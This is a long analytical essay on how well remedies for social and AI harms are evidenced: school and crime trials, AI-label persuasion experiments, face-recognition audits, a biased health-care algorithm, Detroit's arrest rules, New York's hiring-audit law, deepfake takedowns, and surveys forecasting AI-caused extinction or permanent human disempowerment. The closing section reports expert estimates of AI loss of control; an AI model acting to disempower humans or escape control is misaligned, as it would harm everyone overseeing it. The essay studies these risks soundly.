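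The other 77% of programs may still have helped. If a program raised scores by 0.06, the average trial had only a 23% chance of detecting the gain. About as many trials succeeded as we would expect if every program had that same small benefit, although the results varied too much for that to be the whole explanation. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 40% of the trials as uninformative, because the results were about as consistent with a program that worked as with one that didn't. That is a poor return when each trial costs the British funder around £500,000.

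Results in criminal justice are similar. *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (Stevenson, 2023) draws on a survey of 122 randomised trials from the preceding half-century, which tested counselling, job training, boot camps, drug courts and much else. Offending fell significantly in 29 trials (24%), and the estimated effect was at least in the right direction in 77 (63%).

Some of the best-known successes failed when other researchers repeated the trials. In Minneapolis, police officers answering domestic violence calls were randomly assigned either to arrest the suspect or to give advice and order the couple to separate. Arrest led to substantially fewer repeat incidents over six months, and supporters of mandatory arrest laws cited the result across the country. Only one of six further trials found a significant benefit. Hawaii's Project HOPE, which punished each breach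 of probation with a short, certain jail term, also did very well in its first trial. At least 160 places adopted the approach before trials at five new sites found no detectable improvement on ordinary probation.

Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose 12 of every 100 proposed programs work, and researchers test all 100 in trials with a 23% chance of detecting a real benefit. They will identify about three of the 12. If each useless program has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work by chance, about two of the other 88 will also appear to work. More than two in five apparent successes would then be false. If the trials were large enough to detect 80% of real benefits, fewer than one in five would be false.

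Publication makes the successes look larger as well as more common. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined nudges, small changes such as a reminder or a clearer letter that leave people free to choose as before. It covered 126 government trials involving 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government nudge teams in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small samples. Researchers had written up only 16 of the 126 government trials as academic papers.

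Large national programs have done no better than small ones. The website Straight Talk on Evidence identifies 13 cases in which the US government commissioned a large randomised trial of an entire program that Congress had authorised. Eleven of the programs had disappointing average results, one had modest effects and one had sizable effects. Some of the activities that the 11 disappointing programs funded did seem to work.

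### Rossi's iron law

Peter Rossi, co-author of an evaluation textbook, described this pattern in 1987, long before most of these trials. His Iron Law of Evaluation holds that the expected net effect of any large-scale social program is zero.

Taken literally, the law is false. The average effect in the school trials was small, but its confidence interval (0.04 to 0.08) excluded zero. The government nudges also had a clear average benefit. If all 122 crime programs had been useless, about three significant successes would be expected by chance, but there were 29. Unpublished failures could explain the difference only if there were about a thousand of them, though some of the 29 could have come from researchers trying several analyses and reporting the best.

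The law is much closer to the truth as advice to someone about to fund an untested program. About one in eight to one in four of these remedies had a clear benefit, often a small one. Stevenson thinks this is because stabilising forces push people back towards the lives they would have led anyway. For example, a former prisoner may find work through a job program, but the conditions that made work hard to find are still there when the program ends.

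Rossi also proposed a Zinc Law, that only programs likely to fail are evaluated. When a program obviously works, its sponsors see no reason to pay for a trial. Stevenson makes a similar point about subsidised jobs. These schemes almost automatically raise employment while they last, so researchers instead study whether participants keep working afterwards or commit fewer crimes.

We can therefore infer little from the success rates about direct help, such as paying a wrongly arrested person's legal fees. A claim that such payments would make police departments more careful is much more like the claims that usually fail.

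### Vaccines and other successes

Stevenson exempts medicine from her pessimism because drugs and vaccines have had large effects in many places. Treated bed nets are a similar success. A vaccine works through the immune system, which varies less from town to town than a probation office does. A net can protect a child without permanently changing how the family lives.

But most remedies that look promising in medicine fail too. The Coalition cites reviews which found that later and larger trials overturned 50% to 80% of positive results from early clinical studies. The vaccines and drugs that doctors use are the ones that passed. The pattern is similar in business. Google and Microsoft reportedly ran 13,000 randomised tests of new products and strategies, and 80% to 90% found no significant effect. These companies can tolerate this failure rate because they can run so many tests.

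Some social programs have also held up in trials. Straight Talk on Evidence reports strong, repeated evidence that KIPP charter schools substantially raise pupils' achievement. Several trials have found that summer jobs reduce teenagers' involvement in crime, and their violent crime fell by 35% in Boston and 43% in Chicago. The jobs don't seem to raise later wages or improve school results, so a city would have good reason to fund them to reduce violence, but not to improve teenagers' careers.

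### When a remedy works in one place and fails in another

Even a result that isn't due to chance may not carry over to a new setting. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie point out that a trial can show that a remedy worked in one place, but a policymaker needs to know whether it will work in another. That depends on what they call support factors, the other conditions the remedy needs to work. Insecticide-treated bed nets, for example, do the most good where mosquitoes bite indoors at night, and less where they bite earlier in the evening or have become resistant to the insecticide.

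Trials can easily miss support factors. Deaton and Cartwright, whom Stevenson quotes, note that a condition may be the same for everyone in a trial but different elsewhere, so researchers cannot tell from the trial that it matters.

Skilled staff may be one such condition. A Chicago program that taught young people to slow down and think before reacting cut arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50% in its first study, but the effect on later groups was close to zero. The researchers suspected that the program had run short of good counsellors as it grew. Some people credited Project HOPE's early success to an unusually charismatic judge. His personality can't fully explain it, because in a later trial with the same judge, fewer participants failed drug tests or faced new criminal charges, but total arrests and days in jail did not fall.

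What people would get without a program can change too. When researchers tested Head Start, the American preschool program for poor children, about a third of the comparison group went to another preschool. A small difference between the groups might mean that preschool achieves little, or that the other preschools were just as good.

Tests of AI safeguards raise the same difficulties. Human reviewers who catch a hiring program's mistakes when a trial gives them an hour for each application may catch far fewer at a company that gives them two minutes.

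### What trials leave out

Stevenson admits that her evidence covers only limited measures. Researchers can give randomly chosen people money, but they can't assign them to a different social class, and ethics boards won't let them make anyone much worse off. Nobody can test a change to a whole legal system in a small pilot. Many remedies that critics of AI companies want, such as banning a technology or making developers liable for injuries, are closer to changing a legal system than to providing counselling.

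The record of small programs is therefore weak evidence against large reforms and no evidence for them. Stevenson considers systemic reform a reasonable choice but warns that predictions about it rest on disputed theories. *The Precautionary Principle*, one of several replies to her in the New York policy journal Vital City, gives that uncertainty more weight and defends focused changes.

Other replies accept her main finding. Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists* calls it correct and says trials in other social sciences are similarly disappointing. Vital City's *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* concedes that many programs probably don't work at all, but argues that progress comes in small steps. The nudge trials support that argument. A letter that prompts an extra 1.4% of recipients to act adds 14,000 people for every million who receive it, and it costs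 little to send.

Vital City's *The Case for Optimism* objects that Stevenson relies almost entirely on the old survey of 122 trials, although she also discusses many later ones. It points to dozens of newer trials with positive results, including one in which supportive housing in Denver reduced arrests. These trials show that some programs work, but not how often, because the list leaves out the failures.

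The essay is more persuasive about the value of unfavorable results, crediting trials with helping to end harmful or useless programs such as Scared Straight. Petrosino and colleagues found that prison visits were still in use decades after the first unfavorable results, so the trials' influence was slower and less complete than the essay implies. But without a comparison group, officials would have had little evidence beyond the film's 94% figure.

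### Labels on AI-written messages

Experiments have begun to test remedies for AI harms in the same way. One worry is that propagandists will use AI to mass-produce persuasive political messages. Legislators have proposed labels that tell readers when AI wrote a text, and the European Union's AI Act requires some. The theory is that readers who know a machine wrote a message will think about it more critically.

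Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested that theory on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then rated their support again. Few people had firm views on the policies, which included paying college athletes and allowing research on altering the climate. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

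Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Some of that rise may reflect a wish to please the researchers, because there was no comparison group that read no message. The comparison between labels doesn't have this weakness. Support rose by 0.11 points more in the AI-label group than in the group with no label, a difference that chance easily explains. The confidence interval ran from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more, so even at the lower end the label would have removed less than a fifth of the average rise.

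Of the participants, 94.6% noticed the label and believed it. Evaluators would call this a failure of theory, because the remedy reached people as planned but did not have the expected effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

Earlier experiments had given supporters of labels more hope. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. In another, participants liked vaccine messages less if they thought an AI had written them. In a third, though, people considered an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

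The conflict may be smaller than it looks. People can judge an argument unpersuasive and still be swayed by it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. Under most proposed laws, human writing would carry no label, so the useful comparison is between an AI label and none. An experiment that compares AI labels with human ones may partly measure how much readers trust a named human expert. Gallegos and colleagues did find some sign of a difference among older participants, whose support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

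Their result doesn't rule out every use for labels. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers who changed their minds were not necessarily harmed. A label might work better against false claims or messages that pretend to come from a neighbour. The label's wording may also have made the messages more persuasive, since "expert AI model" sounds like a recommendation. Readers may value knowing who wrote a message even if it doesn't change their opinion.

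A law would also have to get labels onto messages from people who want to hide that they used AI, a problem the experiment avoided because the researchers attached every label themselves.

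## Observed AI harms and what happened when remedies were tried

Randomised trials of remedies for AI harms, like the one on labels, are still uncommon. Most of the evidence comes from investigating an injury after it happened, or from running a system many times and counting its mistakes. Either method can show convincingly that there is a problem, but whether it also helps identify a remedy depends on how much the investigators could learn about the cause.

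### What one case can show

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. He was innocent. Face-recognition software had wrongly matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photo of him.

1. Did the event happen? Police and court records settle this.
2. Did the system cause it? The match led detectives to Williams, so they would almost certainly not have arrested him without it.
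3. How often does it happen? A single case shows only that it can.
4. Is it worse than the practice the system replaced? To answer this, we would need the rate of wrongful arrests with and without the software.
5. By what mechanism did it happen? Detectives put the licence photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. The software had already picked someone who looked like the man in the video, so her choice was hardly an independent check.

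The first four answers help determine how much the harm matters. The fourth also bears on one remedy, giving up the software, because police would then return to whatever they did before. But only the fifth does much to suggest a new remedy, here a rule against line-ups based only on a software match. Even then, knowing the mechanism provides only a program theory, an account of how the remedy is supposed to work.

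Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues point out in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that researchers without access to a commercial system can document a disparity, but have difficulty explaining why it arises and even more difficulty working out what to do about it.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The best known of several collections of AI harm reports is the AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors check that it describes a harm or near miss in which an AI system played a part, then group reports of the same event under one number. Stanford University's yearly AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

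That increase doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. The database has no denominator, such as how often people used the systems or how many people were exposed to them, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. If the use of AI doubled over the same year, incidents per use fell by about 22%. The count also rises when journalists take more interest in the subject, even if nothing else changes.

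The incidents also differ in size, so one entry may concern a single arrest and another an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Some harms rarely reach a newspaper because the victims don't know about them. Unlike someone whom police wrongly jail, a job applicant rejected by a program may not realize that anything went wrong and may assume that another candidate was better.

An incident database is still useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur and for tracing the details of a particular one, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a remedy has worked. If a city passed a law and then saw fewer incidents in the database, it would have to rule out that reporters had stopped covering them.

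### Face analysis and public audits

For an audit called Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru assembled their own set of photographs, so they knew how many faces they were testing and could calculate error rates. The photographs showed members of parliament and were much more evenly balanced by gender and skin tone than the usual test sets. In 2017 they ran the photographs through commercial services that guessed whether each face was male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii.

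According to MIT News, the services got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time. For women with the darkest skin, two of the services were wrong more than 46% of the time, little better than chance. Each service was wrong less than 1% of the time for the group it classified most accurately.

The audit was also meant as a remedy. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their results in December 2017, giving them time to respond, and named them publicly the following February. Naming several competitors together pressured each not to be the last to improve. In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' updated systems.

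| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error in August 2018 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 |

Each company's error rate across all the faces fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement did not make results worse for other people.

There is a good case that the audit prompted these changes, though five companies are too few to measure the effect of a public audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. In August 2018 those two misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, worse than any of the three named companies. But nobody had run this test on them in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Their error rates across all faces were already lower than IBM's and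 Megvii's had been in 2017. The stronger evidence is that Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

It is less certain how far the improvement extended. When IBM repeated the audit itself, it reported an error rate of just 3.5% for darker-skinned women, because it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. The companies might also have tuned their products to photographs like those in the audit, although Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared the set with them.

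*Saving Face* (2020) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's systems on several tasks and found the smallest disparities in gender classification, for which both companies had already faced a public audit. This suggests that public audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that auditors measure.

Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from classifying their gender. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST published those results after the three companies had improved their gender classifiers. Gender Shades is therefore strong evidence that companies can reduce a measured error within months if they want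 to, but it provides only very weak evidence that doing so prevented an injury.

The audit may also have contributed to a cruder remedy. In June 2020, during the racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law regulating it. Police forces could still buy it from other companies.

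### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the target it was built to predict and the patients' later outcomes. Outside auditors usually lack this information. American hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to choose patients for programs that offer extra attention from nurses and more appointments. At the large academic hospital in their study, patients with scores in the top 3% entered the program automatically. Doctors considered enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

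The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the score that triggered automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The algorithm did not use race. Its designers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. That is generally true, but hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some Black patients have good reason to distrust doctors. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong.

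Here the mechanism led almost directly to a remedy, which was to predict a different outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs the top 3% accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
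| Flare-ups of chronic illness | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that pays for the program to save money.

The study's results were less encouraging for a popular safeguard, leaving the final decision to a person. Doctors could see a patient's records and overrule the score, but they corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Random selection from patients with the same scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

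The manufacturer, which had no part in the study, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

This is some of the best evidence for any remedy for AI bias, but it concerns the algorithm's scores rather than patients' health. The 84% came from recalculating predictions for existing patients. When the study appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer still hoped to put the changes into a future version. For patients to benefit, hospitals would have to adopt that version, more of the sickest patients would have to enter the program, and the extra care would have to improve their health. The researchers cite evidence that such programs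 work, but that doesn't mean the sickest patients gain the most from them. Someone whose diabetes is just becoming hard to control might gain more than someone with five advanced illnesses. Similarly, HAPIN's gas stoves reduced smoke as intended, but infants still caught pneumonia about as often.

In a simulation from the same study, removing the bias raised the share of Black patients entering the program automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses to replace healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. A real algorithm has to predict next year's illnesses, and the best of the three that the researchers trained reached a share of 26.7%.

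### Wrongful arrests after false matches

One company's engineers can change a prediction target, but preventing another arrest like Robert Williams's depends on what detectives do with a facial recognition match. A more accurate program would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would make fewer mistakes, but officers might also trust it more.

By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Three of them were in Detroit: Michael Oliver in 2019, Robert Williams in 2020 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023. These cases are nearly conclusive evidence that the harm happens, but poor evidence of how often. The count leaves out people who plead guilty to a lesser charge, or whose lawyers never learn that police used the software. It also can't be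 turned into a rate, because nobody has a national total of arrests that began with a match.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition match, or because a witness picked the person out of a line-up that followed directly from one. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

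It is easy to check whether Williams received the payment, but harder to tell whether the new rules will work. They address precisely what led to his arrest, and a court can enforce them for four years, which makes them more promising than a voluntary code. They could still fail if officers treat weak evidence, such as a suspect living near the scene, as independent corroboration.

Counting new cases won't show for years whether the rules work. Detroit had three known wrongful arrests in the five years before the settlement, an average of 0.6 a year. If the rules changed nothing and arrests continued at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next two years would be e^(−0.6 × 2), or about 30%, so two years without a case would be only weak evidence that the rules work. It would take about five years without a case for that chance to fall to 5%. This calculation is still too simple,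 because the police chief had already tightened the rules for line-ups in 2023, after Woodruff sued, and some wrongful arrests become public only when a lawsuit is filed.

A faster test would be to review the case files of every arrest that followed a match, check whether officers had independent evidence at the time, and compare the share that did before and after the settlement. This would show whether police followed the settlement and test part of the theory behind it, without waiting for another wrongful arrest. Comparing Detroit with cities that changed their rules later, or not at all, would make the result more convincing.

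### New York City's audits of hiring software

The evidence that hiring software discriminates is thinner. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, settled its first case about an algorithm, which had automatically rejected older applicants. That was a crude rule, not typical of the subtler bias that worries most critics. Surveys suggest that many employers use AI in hiring, but there is no reliable figure. Employers don't have to publish how biased their human recruiters are, so it is hard to tell whether software is worse.

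New York City tried to remedy the shortage of information and the bias together. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex, which is the tool's selection rate for that group divided by its rate for the group it selects at the highest rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Employers must publish the results and warn applicants that they use the tool.

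The city's law does not ban biased tools. It relies on job seekers to avoid employers with bad results, and on employers to choose fairer tools to escape embarrassment or a lawsuit. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, even though federal agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They and their supervisors found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

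The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision, and the employer decides whether that description fits. A company with no audit on its website may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may be withholding an audit. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

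Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have had another reason. Publishing a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so the law gives employers with the worst tools the strongest reason not to publish. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

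Applicants also couldn't make much use of what did appear. Students often failed to find anything in half an hour, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the same project by one of its partners, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 public audit reports by early November 2024. They tried to find every report rather than check a sample of employers, so the larger number doesn't show that compliance had improved.

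The law did have some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes employers that avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One employer told the Cornell team that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Applicants are better off only if the recruiters who read their applications instead are less biased than the tools, and nobody has measured that.

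In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's information line to complain, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Operators told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

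The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so its review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

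Both DLA Piper and Timko and Schmidt's firm sell employers advice on complying with such laws, so they have an interest in predicting stricter enforcement. But the findings came from the Comptroller, and the department accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations without them. It also told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under this law it would see little such evidence no matter how many employers failed to comply.

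Evaluators would call this largely an implementation failure. If few employers publish their audits and almost nobody reads them, the law's record can't show whether publicity makes hiring fairer. A revised law could require every employer to state whether it uses such a tool and to send audits to a public register. Researchers would then at least have a count of the employers that use these tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how the tools affect employees.

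### Sexual deepfakes and the duty to remove them

The harm is clearer to victims of sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos that show real people naked or having sex. In 2023 a 14-year-old girl in Texas learned that a classmate had used an app to turn ordinary photographs of her into nude ones and had sent them round her school. Some of the images stayed on Snapchat for months, until a senator's office intervened. Cases like hers leave no doubt that the harm is real and serious, but it is much less certain how common it is, because many victims tell nobody and others never see the images.

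Her case helped bring about the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a request process. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply.

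By early October 2026 the duty to remove images had been in force for less than five months, too short to show a change in how many people suffer this abuse. But in 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a similar remedy. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictitious people on X, formerly Twitter. They reported half under the platform's own rule against non-consensual nudity and half as breaches of copyright, which American law gives platforms a strong incentive to act on. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others.

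The images were alike and on the same platform, so the difference almost certainly came from the kind of complaint. The result suggests that a platform will remove an image quickly when it has a legal reason to, and that its own policy may have little effect. Victims seldom own the copyright in a fake image of themselves, so the new law extends similar protection to people who could not use copyright law. Fifty images on one platform can't show how other companies will behave, or how X will respond to the new law.

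Prompt removal may prevent only part of the harm. In January 2024, a post on X with fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views in the 17 hours before the platform took it down. A company could take nearly three times as long and still comply with the new law. For a schoolgirl, the damage may be done once her classmates have seen a fake picture of her. The removal duty also depends on victims finding each image and asking for its removal, and it does not cover copies saved on people's phones.

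An evaluation should therefore measure several outcomes. Researchers could repeat the Michigan experiment under the new law to see whether platforms meet the deadline. Annual surveys that ask teenagers the same questions would better show whether fewer people make these images. A rise in requests would be hard to interpret, since it might mean more abuse or more victims who know where to ask for help.

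### How the evidence compares

| Harm | Certainty about the harm | Remedy | Certainty about the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in guessing the sex of darker-skinned women | High, from direct tests | A public audit that names companies | Fairly high for the task tested, low for other tasks |
| Health-care scores that understate Black patients' needs | High, from patient records | Predicting health as well as cost | High for bias in the scores, low for patients' health |
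| Wrongful arrests after false face matches | High that they happen, low on how often | Detroit's limits on arrests and line-ups | Moderate, because the rules fit the mechanism but too few cases exist to show an effect |
| Biased hiring software | Moderate that it is widespread | Published audits and notices | Low, with poor compliance and no measure of discrimination |
| Sexual deepfakes | High that they happen, low on how often | Removal within 48 hours of a request | Moderate for removing reported images, low for reducing the abuse |

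Certainty about a harm does not predict certainty about its remedy. The wrongful arrests are as well documented as the bias in the health-care algorithm, but there is much better evidence for changing the algorithm than for changing police procedure. The remedies with the best evidence corrected a measurable property of one system. A company's engineers could make the change themselves, and somebody could run the same test again. The evidence is weakest for remedies that work only if many employers, officials or police officers comply.

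Part of this pattern comes from what researchers chose to measure. They judged the face-analysis and health-care remedies by error rates and scores, which those remedies affect more directly than a change in the law affects arrests or job losses. If someone followed the patients for five years, the health-care remedy might look less impressive. Compliance isn't always weak either. X, for example, responded quickly to copyright complaints.

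Five cases are also a small sample, and all of them are American. They are famous partly because the harm was vivid or the result striking, so they can't show what share of AI harms have a remedy that works. A better estimate would need a list of remedies drawn up before their results were known. The Institute of Education Sciences in effect made such a list when it commissioned trials of 90 school programs.

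## Evidence on AI catastrophe and on ways to prevent it

An AI catastrophe has not happened, so nobody can examine its effects the way lawyers and researchers could examine Detroit's police files and the health-care algorithm's scores. Estimates of its probability come from asking people what they expect and from watching what present systems do when something goes wrong. The evidence about prevention is also indirect, mostly expert opinion and laboratory tests on current models.

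### Forecasts of catastrophe

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 170 people to forecast threats to humanity. About half were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours doing so, first alone and then in online groups. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, though they distrust its results. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of debate in which they could earn money for persuading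 others.

Surveys reach more people but require much less of them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, it received responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered the question with that wording. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

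The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results did not appear until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%.

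The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also surveys a standing panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. Panel members answered once assuming slow progress, with AI in 2030 only a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI in 2030 able to match or surpass the best humans.

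| Forecast | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022, AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
| Researchers' survey, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, at any date | 5% |
| Researchers' survey, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
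| Panel experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |

These outcomes differ too much for the table to show a trend. A tenth of humanity could die without the species going extinct, and people could permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying.

Only the two surveys of researchers asked the same question, and the doubling of their median answer is less impressive than it sounds. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their minds. Across three pooled versions of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the median would have fallen below 10% if slightly fewer had done so.

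Nine in ten of the people invited to the 2023 survey did not reply. They may have been less worried than those who did, or just busier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for participation bias, but such checks can't establish what people who never answered believe. The choice of respondents can matter a lot. Before a Harvard event on existential risk, people who had chosen to attend gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question.

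The wording of questions also has a large effect on forecasts. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2098. The two questions are not identical, but a gap of 56 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

The panel's forecasters put the risk by 2100 five times as high in the scenario with rapid progress as in the one with slow progress. They weren't estimating the effect of a policy, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily remove four fifths of the risk. AI might progress slowly because it turned out to be hard to build, and a world like that would differ in many ways from one in which governments had held companies back.

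The panel closed before the events of July 2026, which further alarmed some specialists. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

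The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. They have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which is a reason to listen to them, but the interviews can't show how common their views are.

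Agreement among forecasters is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. The median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' answers. Language models learn from much the same text, including years of discussion of these surveys, so their answers are not independent opinions.

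### Whether the numbers can guide policy

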